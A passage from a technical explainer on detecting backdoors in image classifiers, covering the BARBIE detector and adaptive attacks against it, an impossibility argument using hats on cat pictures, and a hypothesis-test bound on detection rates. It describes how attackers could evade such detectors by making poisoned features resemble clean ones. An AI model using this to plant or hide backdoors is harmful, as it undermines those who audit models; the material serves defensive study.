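Some backdoors have less influence outside their intended setting. For example, if the attacker tailors a trigger to one image, that image's triggered features may quickly stop determining the model's answer once they are mixed with another image's features. BARBIE therefore uses several measures for many pairs of classes, including individual scores, averages and differences between the two directions. It constructs the feature vectors by optimisation, so the defender needs no triggered images.

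Zhang and colleagues tested BARBIE against two adaptive attacks, one that makes latent representations more similar and one that makes them more diverse. Both attacks use extra loss terms, which implies that the attacker controls training and not only the data. They report that BARBIE resisted both and also detected attacks designed to defeat latent separability.

These tests give the attacker more control than those for CCA-UD and AGPD. But the two attacks change how similar the features are, whereas BARBIE measures how much the features influence the output. An attack that trained the network to have normal competition scores would test BARBIE more directly. BARBIE can detect that a model has a backdoor but, unlike a clustering detector, doesn't identify the training samples that caused it.

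### A trigger that could be a natural feature

Testing cannot show that a detector works against every possible attack. Khaddaj and colleagues illustrate why with their example of cats in hats.

Suppose an attacker pastes the hats onto the pictures as a trigger in one case, and the photographer happens to collect exactly the same pictures in another. Because the two training sets are identical, a detector must flag the same images in both. Its true-positive rate in the first case therefore equals the share of hat pictures that it wrongly flags in the second. More computing power or a better clustering algorithm can't change this.

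The conclusion applies to a detector that assumes nothing about the structure of the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues then assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. Under a formal version of this assumption, they derive a detection algorithm with theoretical guarantees, and they find that it also works in practice. The guarantees don't cover a backdoor that is weaker than some natural feature. A clean dataset also has a strongest feature, so a defender can't determine from the assumption alone whether the data is poisoned.

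### Detection as a hypothesis test

Statistics gives a more precise limit once a defender has settled on a set of features. Let P₀ be the distribution of those features for clean samples in a class, and P₁ the distribution for poisoned ones. Suppose that the samples are independent. For any rule that decides which samples to flag,

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P₀, P₁),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ assign to the same set of outcomes. If TV is 0.1 and the defender accepts a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, no detector using those features can find more than 11 per cent of the poison.

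The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on hypothesis testing, shows that the best rule for any given false-positive rate flags samples that are sufficiently more likely under P₁ than under P₀. The table shows this rule's results for two normal distributions with the same standard deviation s and means D apart, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

| D/s | Highest possible true-positive rate |
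|---|---|
| 4 | 95% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 0 | 1% |

A real defender will usually do worse, because the rule requires knowing both distributions. Activation clustering, SPECTRE and SCAn can be seen as estimating these distributions from the data under different assumptions. An adaptive attack can succeed by bringing P₁ close to P₀, which lowers the limit for every detector that uses the same features, or by making the defender's estimates wrong while the limit stays high.

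The limit applies only to the chosen features. A fixed network's features contain at most as much information for telling clean images from poisoned ones as the images themselves, and can contain much less. A trigger that has almost vanished from the features may still be obvious in the pixels. LFPD used this by comparing image details and retraining the network to preserve them.

Trusted data can also supply information that the identical training sets lack. If hats occur naturally in 3 per cent of cat pictures, an independent trusted sample should contain some. The chance that n trusted cat pictures contain none is 0.97ⁿ, which is 74 per cent for ten pictures and 5 per cent for a hundred. Ten trusted images per class, the number in AGPD's main tests, would therefore give little evidence of whether a rare feature is natural. A hundred would give much more, provided they came from the same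 source as the clean training data and the attacker had not influenced them.
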